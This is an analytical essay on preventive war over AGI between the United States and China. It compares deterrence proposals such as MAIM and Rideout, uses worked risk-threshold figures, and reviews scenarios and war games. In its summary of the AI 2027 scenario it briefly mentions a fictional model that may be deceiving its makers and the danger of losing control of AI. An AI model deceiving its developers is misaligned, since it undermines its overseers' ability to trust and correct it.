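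The next table applies the worked case to three steps on the ladder, using invented figures for the chances of success and the risks of nuclear war. Covert sabotage gets a low chance of success because, according to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have.

| Step | Chance it stops the rival | Risk of nuclear war | Highest risk a rational leader accepts | Highest risk a prospect-theory leader accepts | Highest risk a rational leader accepts if decline is −70 |
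|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 32% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 4% | 5.3% | 3% | 54% |
| Missile strikes | 80% | 20% | 8.2% | 5% | 65% |

A rational leader who values decline at −10 would use covert sabotage and open cyberattacks but not missiles. A prospect-theory leader who has the same values but measures gains and losses from today's position would use only covert sabotage. If decline is valued at −70, the rational leader would also use missiles. A leading state that expects its rival to stop at cyberattacks may decide that it can survive them and finish its project.

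Hendrycks and Khoja expect each step of escalation to show that the attacker is willing to take the next one. It might, but attackers don't always know how far they have escalated. In 1962, American crews used explosives to signal to a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

### Backing down in public

Under MAIM, the leading state's government would have to stop a prestigious national project because a rival has threatened to wreck it. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray any deal to do so as weak and a surrender to blackmail, even if it served the country. They also note that anti-war feeling could push a government into a settlement it should refuse.

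A small political penalty can undo deterrence. In the first row of the earlier table that shows any deterrent effect, a failed bid is 5 worse for the leader than stopping, and a rational leader stops if the chance of success is below 20 per cent. If stopping under threat also carried a domestic political penalty of 5, stopping and failing would be equally bad for the leader, and any chance of success would be a reason to carry on. If voters would punish the leader for failing too, the threshold would rise again.

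Kennedy dealt with a similar problem in 1962 by keeping secret his promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. An AI agreement would be harder to hide, because it would involve inspectors in data centres and orders to some of the country's largest companies. A leader might find it easier to present the pause as a safety measure both countries had chosen, and Hendrycks and colleagues' emphasis on the danger of losing control of AI would support that explanation.

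A leader who announced a precise red line and then let a rival cross it would look weak, which may be why Snyder and Borghard found that leaders usually avoid such clear threats. Hendrycks and Khoja's support for some ambiguity fits this finding. Ambiguity gives a leader room to back down, but a rival who knows that will take the threat less seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments will have little trouble justifying sabotage to their own people once experts grasp what superintelligence means. This may be true for a Chinese leader who controls the news. An American president would have to justify the attack to voters who might see the target as only a foreign company's data centre, and who would learn from the same experts that attacking it might lead to nuclear war.

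### Preparing to strike Chinese data centres

MAIM assumes that each state can threaten the other's AGI projects. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS considers what the United States should do if China gets close to AGI first. He divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The report's summary recommends an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene, but it doesn't mention military strikes.

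Stokes was more explicit at an online event in September 2026. He said the United States should start preparing for scenarios in which it would have to take extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He did not propose an attack now, but said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Conventional bombs could destroy a data centre, he said, but using them would cross a major threshold that the two countries have never crossed.

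This proposal also treats the United States as a single actor deciding when to act. But Stokes pays more attention to organisations than Hendrycks and colleagues do, because he asks beforehand what the agencies would need to know. CNAS also wants better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and warns that the four phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, observable moment. In that case the agencies might never be able to tell a president that China was about to reach AGI.

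If agencies decide what evidence would justify a strike, as Stokes wants, their analysts may look harder for that evidence than for signs that a strike is unnecessary. An exercise could reduce this risk by also requiring players to specify what would rule out a strike. It should also test whether a strike would stay limited, since the Joint Chiefs thought in 1963 that attacking China's nuclear programme would take many sorties.

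CNAS's advice to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI weakens the case for bombing, because Washington would have less reason to attack if it were more confident of catching up. If theft would reduce the harm of decline from −10 to −4, a rational leader's risk threshold would fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

Under prospect theory, a president's decision would also depend on what the president sees as normal. A president used to American leadership in AI would probably judge outcomes against that lead, and so take more risk than one who had accepted decline. Repeated public discussion of strikes might make second place seem even less acceptable.

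Preparations to strike could deter China if its leaders knew about them and knew what would trigger an attack. If they learned only that the Pentagon was studying their data centres, they might hide and disperse them, which would make the next American estimate of China's progress less reliable.

### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cybersecurity and by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

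He argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and will be much better at some things than others, so no single moment will let one country dominate. Discoveries in fields such as biology will still need testing, and factories will still need time to make new products. He also cites reports that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology widely matters as much as having the best model.

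Mazarr knows that this argument has to persuade leaders as well as be correct. He expects the slow and uneven pace of progress to be "apparent enough to leaders on all sides" to calm them. That relies heavily on the people who brief them. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in a RAND exercise wanted a quick way to judge whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Real officials might want the same thing and get only conflicting opinions.

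The commitment problem also applies to the promise not to attack, because a state would be most tempted to break it when it thought it was about to lose everything. Mazarr himself says that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He relies more on resilience, so that a government would gain little by breaking its promise.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two of his colleagues, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy is mainly to make the American AI industry better able to survive attacks and to develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller also considers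 ways to avert a preventive attack.

The first part reduces what an enemy could achieve by attacking. In the table of steps on the ladder, missile strikes have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the rival, and a rational attacker who counts decline as −70 would accept up to a 65 per cent risk of nuclear war. If dispersal and defences cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, the same attacker would accept a risk of up to 32 per cent, which is much lower but still enormous.

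The second part can lower the threshold further, because it makes falling behind less dangerous. If good countermeasures led an American leader to count decline as −20 instead of −70, the risk threshold for an attack certain to stop the rival would fall from 70 to 20 per cent for a rational leader, and from 86 to about 18 per cent for a prospect-theory leader who measured from today's position. A false report that China was about to reach AGI would also do less harm, because the leader could wait for better evidence at less risk. A president who had neither issued a threat nor given in to one would also not have to back down in public.

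### What Rideout would cost

Rideout depends less on any one model of how leaders make decisions than MAIM or a plan to strike does. Resilience gives Mazarr's strategy much of the same advantage, but its promises work only if each government believes the other. Frelinger and Mueller's measures would still help if the other side were irrational, badly informed or mainly concerned with staying in power.

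The most serious objection to Rideout is that AGI might be able to improve itself rapidly. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the strategy, suggests that in that case riding out the transition might only postpone a country's irrelevance. Defences designed this year might be useless against weapons that a superintelligence invents next year. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM rests on the same fear. Rideout also helps less if a rival loses control of its AI, since protecting American data centres would not stop the rival from building a dangerous system.

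According to the same post, Rideout would probably cost more than RAND suggests. The plans described in the post include a Strategic AI Response Agency, a National Intelligence Center for AI, and dispersed and hardened infrastructure, which would all take money and engineers away from developing AI. Its other criticism is that calling intelligence on AGI unreliable is inconsistent with relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI. However, an agency may find it easier to observe a new weapon in testing than to judge how close a research programme is to AGI, although the weapon may be almost ready by the time anyone sees it.

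China could also misread the defences. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its AI projects and rejects talks, other states can take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. A Chinese leader who accepted this reasoning might see American preparations to ride out the transition as preparations to dominate it, and might want to attack before those preparations were complete. The assurances and openness that Mazarr proposes are meant to prevent that mistake, so Rideout would probably be safer if combined with them.

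Rideout is also an American strategy, and it does little to reduce what China would lose by coming second. If China's leader still valued decline at −70, better American defences would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed but would not make the leader less afraid of decline. China would need its own secure second strike and countermeasures, and an American government that wanted to avoid a preventive war would have to let China build them.

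## What do assessments of preventive war over AGI assume?

Proposals to deter or survive attacks on AI projects assume that somebody might attack, but analysts disagree widely about how likely that is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the low end.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, leave the technical questions aside and ask what AGI would mean for international stability if progress towards it continued quickly. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the four variables they use:

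1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how well the different ways of preventing it would work
3. what each of those would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

A leader who weighs these four things and attacks only if force looks worthwhile behaves much like a rational unitary state. Burdette and Demelash draw on Fearon's 1995 article about why such states fight.

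### How much power would AGI give its first owner?

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to attack. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that losing the race is much less frightening if AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage.

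Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would enable a state to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. The state would need either to destroy the rival's weapons before they could be used or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores almost simultaneously. Nobody could rehearse such a strike, so Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate how likely one would be to work.

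Suppose the attacker had to destroy 150 launchers and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the results were independent, it would destroy all of them only 22 per cent of the time.

The defender could also make the task harder. Fearon mentions using decoys, hiding weapons inside the attacker's own country, and keeping command systems off any network. He credits a colleague with the idea that, if AGI made submarines detectable in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He makes an exception for an AGI that could control people's minds, but thinks nuclear weapons might then be a fairly minor concern.

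Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair warning against ruling anything out, but Fearon's case rests mainly on how many things must go right in a disarming strike, which would remain a problem even for a very intelligent attacker. His argument is weaker for the period before countermeasures are ready. He accepts that AGI might reduce the damage a first striker could expect, and that the victim's efforts to restore its deterrent could create new dangers.

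Fearon also thinks few leaders would see enough benefit in a disarming strike to attempt one deliberately. He worries more that, in a crisis, each side would fear the other striking first. He sets aside "crazy or highly risk-acceptant" leaders, noting that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear them.

Prospect theory makes it harder to disregard those leaders, because it predicts that ordinary people will take extreme risks in some situations. In the example of the 150 launchers, the strike has a 78 per cent chance of leaving the victim able to retaliate. If decline counts as −70 and any retaliation as −100, a rational leader would accept a risk of up to 70 per cent and so would refuse to strike. A prospect-theory leader with the same values would accept up to 86 per cent and order the strike. This leader would not have to be crazy, but would have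 to reject Fearon's view that a country with a secure deterrent can live with decline.

### Would leaders believe it?

Fearon's technical argument can restrain only leaders who accept it. A government that misjudges a rival's AGI may dismiss a real threat and be overtaken without a war, or it may go to war over an advantage that would never have appeared.

Rendall and colleagues expect the first mistake to be common for now. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, so they will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

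A calculation shows how much depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a leader rates a rival's decisive advantage at −70, a rival's AGI without such an advantage at 0 and nuclear war at −100.

| Chance the leader gives to the rival gaining a decisive advantage | Rational leader's risk threshold | Prospect-theory leader's risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 63% | 67% |

Switching between the two models moves the threshold by a few percentage points at most, while changing what the leader believes makes it about 20 times as high. This supports Mueller's view that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about AGI than on the technology itself.

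It also shows how easily restraint based on disbelief could end. The organisational model would change the conclusion of Rendall and colleagues the most, because an intelligence report could move a leader from the first row to the second within hours. A leader would learn of an intelligence explosion only from the agencies' reports, and the false report about the Chinese ship was convincing enough for aircraft to take off.

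Clark describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI may become, which could encourage an attack, or say little and hope the technology proves stabilising when it arrives. Clark says most people would immediately choose to inform policymakers, but doesn't think this settles the matter. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

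Saying nothing to leaders about AGI is also risky, because a leader who first took it seriously during an emergency briefing would have had no chance to hear arguments like Fearon's. It is probably better to tell leaders early both how powerful AGI could be and how hard it is to disarm a nuclear state.

Beliefs about the rival's plans can also be wrong. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes CNAS as publishing a report that suggested such strikes. Stokes had only proposed preparing for them. A Chinese official who read only the entry might conclude that influential Americans wanted to bomb China soon.

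### Could an attack stay limited?

To choose war, even a leader convinced that decline would be terrible must think that an attack could work without leading to something worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains how a leader might reach that conclusion. It assumes that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. It also assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because people who want the United States to race for it usually claim this.

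On these assumptions, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia. A full-scale nuclear war would be just as bad for them, but they might believe a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Since Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war, it might not retaliate. Katzke and Futerman add that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it might seem less provocative.

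They describe three situations in which a state could race without much risk of being attacked:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the assumption that states are well informed.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves, so it can't be sure of winning.

In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash say leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. They agree with Katzke and Futerman about what could lead to an attack, but think leaders are unlikely to hold all these beliefs at once.

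If each of the three beliefs had a 30 per cent chance of taking hold, and they were independent, all three would take hold less than 3 per cent of the time. But they are unlikely to be independent. A government terrified of a rival's AGI would have a strong motive to believe that a limited strike would work, and it would be receptive to officials who wanted to strike. If the first belief gave each of the other two an 80 per cent chance of taking hold, the chance of all three would be about 19 per cent.

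A war that starts over something else could also lead to attacks on AI projects. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that in such a war either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. AI could therefore add substantial risk to relations between the two countries even if a preventive attack is unlikely.

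Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing defeats its own purpose. They warn that a race could lead to war, that a state could lose control of a superintelligence, and that whoever controlled one could gain enough power at home to end democracy. They therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to.

The domestic-politics model could overturn this result. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country and racing while its rival holds back is worth 5. A leader who cares only about the country will hold back if the rival does. But the power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger to the country may attract its leader. If controlling a superintelligence is worth an extra 8 to the leader, racing is worth 13 to the leader, who will race even if certain that the rival won't. A rival that knows this has a reason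 to attack.

Restraint also requires each state to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and inspections would reveal too many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description seems closer to the present situation, since companies develop the most advanced models largely as commercial products. The separate government project that Katzke and Futerman have in mind might be easier to identify.

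### What would the winner do with its power?

A state that could dominate its rivals might choose not to. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst outcome foreign governments might fear, in which the United States uses AI to threaten their countries' survival. They think a decisive advantage may well be impossible, but warn that a government afraid enough of being trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

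That government would have to believe that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would then want to trample others. A Chinese leader who gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of being trampled at 12.5 per cent. If trampling counts as −70 and nuclear war as −100, a rational leader would attack only if the risk of nuclear war were below about 8.8 per cent. If Washington persuaded the leader that the chance of hostile intentions was only 20 per cent, the chance of being trampled would fall to 5 per cent and the threshold to 3.5 per cent. An attack with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war would then no longer look worthwhile.

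So partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a war. It may not have to be permanent either, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first is a version of the commitment problem that they call a power shift. If a country breaks its promise, a penalty that seems heavy today could be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. Reputation may not help much either, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

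The second obstacle is a type shift, the possibility that a country's intentions will change. A new president may want different things from the last one, and the same president may become more aggressive once domination is possible. Here Patell and Guest depart from the rational unitary-state model, which normally treats a state's aims as fixed.

One response is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. Others include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. Patell and Guest accept that even a large effort might not reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but they think real rivals would be less certain.

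Changing the model affects Patell and Guest's proposal most on the Chinese side. They focus on threats to a country's survival, but under the domestic-politics model a leader also wants to keep power. Xi might believe an American promise to respect China's sovereignty and still fear that defeat in the race would discredit him within the party. The United States can't guarantee that his colleagues would forgive him, even if it promises not to invade China or interfere in its politics.

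### Would a state attack to stop a monopoly or to keep one?

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive attack. In their main comparison, a state appears more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

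Their variables suggest some reasons why a state might be more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. AGI might also give its owner better cyberweapons and intelligence, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and less likely to bring heavy retaliation. A state about to lose a monopoly also fits Copeland's description of the most likely attacker.

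Loss aversion does not necessarily strengthen the ranking, because the state with a monopoly and the trailing state are both trying to avoid a loss. The next table compares the leaders of two countries. AGI has raised the first country's position from 0 to 10, and it would fall back to 0 if its rival got AGI too. The second country, from the original worked case, would fall from 0 to −10 if a rival gained a monopoly. Nuclear war counts as −100 for both, and the prospect-theory figures use the 1992 formulas.

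| Leader | Risk threshold for preventing a rival's monopoly | Risk threshold for preserving a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10% | 9.1% |
| Prospect theory, sees the position under threat as normal | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Prospect theory, sees the lower position as normal | 1.7% | 1.5% |

With equal stakes, the leader who has a monopoly is slightly more cautious in every row, because nuclear war would leave that leader further below their starting position. Loss aversion could even weaken the ranking for a while. A leader who got AGI only a few weeks earlier might still see the monopoly as a bonus, which would put them in the bottom row while the trailing leader was in the middle one. Levy's view that people adjust quickly to gains suggests this caution would not last long.

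The ranking must therefore come from differences in what the two states could gain or in what they would risk by attacking. If an attack carried an 8 per cent risk of nuclear war for the trailing state but only 3 per cent for the state with AGI, a rational leader would attack in either position. A leader who behaved as prospect theory predicts, and who saw the position under threat as normal, would attack only to preserve a monopoly, as Burdette and Demelash's ranking suggests.

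Domestic politics could reverse the ranking. Suppose the trailing leader would lose an office worth 20 if the rival gained a monopoly, while the leader with AGI could explain away the rival's success and stay in power. Both would lose office after a nuclear war. The threshold would then be 25 per cent for the trailing leader and only about 7.7 per cent for the leader with AGI, so the government losing the race would be more likely to attack.

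History offers little support for either version, and the American atomic monopoly ended without an attack.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller suggests that war over AI would happen only if deterrence failed and AI made leaders more interested in using force. He concentrates on deterrence and sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three approaches.

**Protect and preempt.** A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating its AI facilities. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and redundant data centres, and Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on such measures. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and its rival can look for whatever is left unprotected. These measures also do little to discourage an attack that the rival would lose almost nothing by trying, as might be true of some cyberattacks.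 Preempting means damaging the rival's weapons before it can use them, which could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

A state can threaten to retaliate if a rival attacks its AI industry. Threatening to damage the rival's AI industry in return may not be enough, because a rival that is losing the race may be happy to see both countries' projects destroyed. Threats of worse punishment are harder to believe if the original attack was small, and they may not deter a rival that expects to keep its role secret.

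A state can use reassurance and rewards to make not attacking more attractive to its rival, for example by sharing technology, allowing inspections or leaving some of its own AI facilities vulnerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning of what desperate leaders may do. Rewards work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well.

The approaches can conflict. A government can't protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and openness that reduces suspicion can also reveal targets to an attacker. Mueller favours measures that help in one way without doing harm in another, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack.

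Reassurance would be easiest if China did not much mind coming second. If China chose to copy American AGI, as Mueller thinks it might, it could be because its leaders expected to be better at using the technology. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Either belief would make an American breakthrough look less like a permanent defeat.

All three approaches assume that a leader decides whether to attack. Mueller follows Blainey and Lin-Greenberg in holding that wars don't start by accident, so his framework is the most vulnerable to objections from the organisational model. If a country's data centres suffered 20 serious unexplained failures a year, and investigators wrongly blamed a rival for 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be about 18 per cent. A promise to retaliate would then make an engineering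 fault a reason for war. Duplicate facilities would still help, because a government that could keep working would have more time to find the real cause.

### Arguments about technology and arguments about leaders

Fearon disagrees with Katzke and Futerman more about technology than about leaders. Katzke and Futerman take the claim that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence from supporters of a race and work out what would follow if it were true, without trying to prove it. Fearon rejects the claim. He would lose much of his reason for thinking preventive attacks unnecessary if AGI were proven able to find and destroy every submarine. Katzke and Futerman would lose their reason for expecting a preventive attack if this were proven impossible.

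Burdette and Demelash's disagreement with the pessimists also depends partly on technical questions about how quickly AGI would spread and how long the first state's lead would last. But they also have to judge whether frightened leaders would convince themselves that an attack could stay limited, which no one can determine by measuring AI progress.

Mueller's disagreement with Rendall and colleagues has even less to do with technology. None of them claims to know what AGI will be able to do. Mueller thinks leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. Rendall and colleagues think a leader might risk nuclear war over a decisive advantage, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Kennedy's record partly supports both views, since he accepted a high risk of disaster but rejected the air strike.

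## What do scenarios and war games assume, and what do they show?

Analysts cannot watch a leader decide whether to attack an AGI project, so some have written scenarios about such decisions, and others have run war games in which people or language models play the leaders. A scenario's writer controls what every leader thinks. Players in a war game make their own choices, but the designer decides what they know and what counts as winning.

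### Leaders in two written scenarios

*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, appeared in April 2025. It describes a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent.

In one scenario, China's leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's best model in 2026. Their spies think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so the leaders must either take the current model or wait for a better one. If the next model would be twice as valuable, a rational state would wait as long as its chance of stealing that model was more than half its chance of stealing the current one. China waits, and steals a newer model in early 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

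In one scenario, China is falling behind the United States in an intelligence explosion by August 2027, and its leaders consider moving against Taiwan to cut off American AI companies' supply of chips. They decide against it because the American companies already have most of their chips at home, so losing Taiwan's factories would slow them too late to matter. A war could also turn nuclear, or American missiles could cripple China's data centres.

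The Chinese leaders here compare where each option would leave their country, as the rational model predicts. Prospect theory would probably predict the same choice, because an invasion offers little hope of recovering the lost position. The domestic-politics model might predict a different one, because a leader who had staked a career on catching up could gain from a popular war over Taiwan even if it did nothing for Chinese AI.

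The main American decision comes in October, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be deceiving its makers. With China about two months behind, a committee of officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. This is much closer to Allison's bureaucratic politics model than to one that treats the state as a single actor, since two people changing their minds would reverse American policy. In both endings, the two governments later sign a treaty that their AI systems have largely negotiated, so neither leader has to choose between permanent decline and an attack.

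Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear power. He expected China to compete mainly by stealing American AI companies' secrets, because their security was poor. If China stole the key secrets just before an intelligence explosion, the United States would lose the lead that might have given it time to be careful.

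Aschenbrenner also proposed a deal in which the United States and its allies, once well ahead, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects, and promise not to use it against them. On Aschenbrenner's own assumptions, this deal runs into the commitment problem. A rational Chinese leader who saw such a lead coming, and counted it as −70 on the scale of the worked case, would have good reason to attack before it arrived. Aschenbrenner warned that the race might end during a world war, but he wrote far more about preventing theft than about preventing an attack.

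The five questions show where each work mixes its models:

| | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Leaders, with hawkish advisers and a divided committee | China as one actor, but America as companies and a slow government |
| How do outcomes count? | Mostly as final positions | As final positions |
| Small probabilities? | No odds for nuclear war | No odds for nuclear war |
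| Information and execution? | Good spying, but poor knowledge of what the AI wants | Competent Chinese spies and careless American companies |
| The leader's own fate? | A minor theme | Almost absent |

Aschenbrenner applied the organisational model to the United States and the rational model to China. If he had applied the organisational model to both, he might have expected Chinese agencies to steal the wrong files or misjudge the American lead, as American analysts misjudged China's bomb programme in 1964.

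Neither work is evidence about how leaders behave, because the authors chose every decision. But both are specific enough for a reader to find the step that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a sentence like "China would strike rather than lose". *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so players' choices shaped some of its story.

### When a government falls behind in Intelligence Rising

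Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from a treaty to an invasion, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. The teams act at the same time, and a facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

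Most games had 8 to 12 players, though five games at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. Players in the other games included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI and insurance companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leading side from reaching the most advanced AI. A typical attack was a cyber operation meant to halt the leading side's research or steal the result. Some players used conventional forces, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say exactly how many games ended in each kind of attack, and facilitators had filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

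Sometimes a government attacked because it thought its rival's companies were neglecting safety, rather than because it feared decline. Both fears are behind MAIM. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. Facilitators in almost every game let teams delay a finished system because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Tan's model predicts that a state will also choose not to delay if it is sure its rival will deploy.

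Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war. They also came to think that a Chinese victory would be far better than a global catastrophe if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In the worked case, this would move the value of second place from −70 towards −10, but only if the winner kept its promise. They admit that ensuring this would be very hard.

The rules may have encouraged attacks. Each team has conditions for victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. A player who cared only about winning would count second place and nuclear war as equally bad, so their risk threshold would be almost 100 per cent. Most players probably tried to behave as a government would, but they could see the end of the game coming and would not have to live with the results of the last turn.

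The players, most of them from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that their views could have influenced all three stages. The players' attacks show that people who know about AI find a preventive attack a natural move when they are losing, but not that Xi or an American president would.

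### Advising the president in Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players acted as the president's advisers. They met under a simulated national security adviser to recommend a policy. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

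The exercise is part of a series. According to Girven, who also works on the series, RAND ran 52 two-hour games across nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The total of more than 1,400 player hours implies an average of about 13 players per game.

In Two Moonshots, players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for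 an understanding with Beijing.

Two Moonshots gives more weight to organisations than most formal models do, because the players had to judge whether to believe the spies' timetable and the company's claim. They also argued about what was slowing AI companies down. If officials behaved the same way, those most convinced that AGI would be decisive would also be the most inclined to skip the checks that might prove them wrong.

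But the exercise can't show that the belief caused the aggressive advice. Some players may have been hawks who found it easy to believe in a first-mover advantage. The players also advised an imaginary president, so they never had to give the order or risk losing an election or being blamed for a war.

### Other games about crises with China

Designers can deal with the first of these problems by randomly assigning players to different versions of a game. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did this with experienced players. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on the strategies the players chose. This is a reason not to assume that any news about a rival's AI will alarm a government. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the games concerned military uses of more ordinary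 AI.

Players have also faced a choice between defeat and nuclear war in games with no AGI in them. A CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes 12 games in which a team playing China saw its invasion of Taiwan failing. Seven of the teams recommended using nuclear weapons, and the American teams responded in four different ways:

- In two games they withdrew and let China keep part of the island.
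- In one they attacked China's nuclear forces, and China still kept part of the island.
- In three they attacked Chinese cities, which led to a global war.
- In one they used nuclear weapons against Chinese military targets, and the two sides returned to where they had started.

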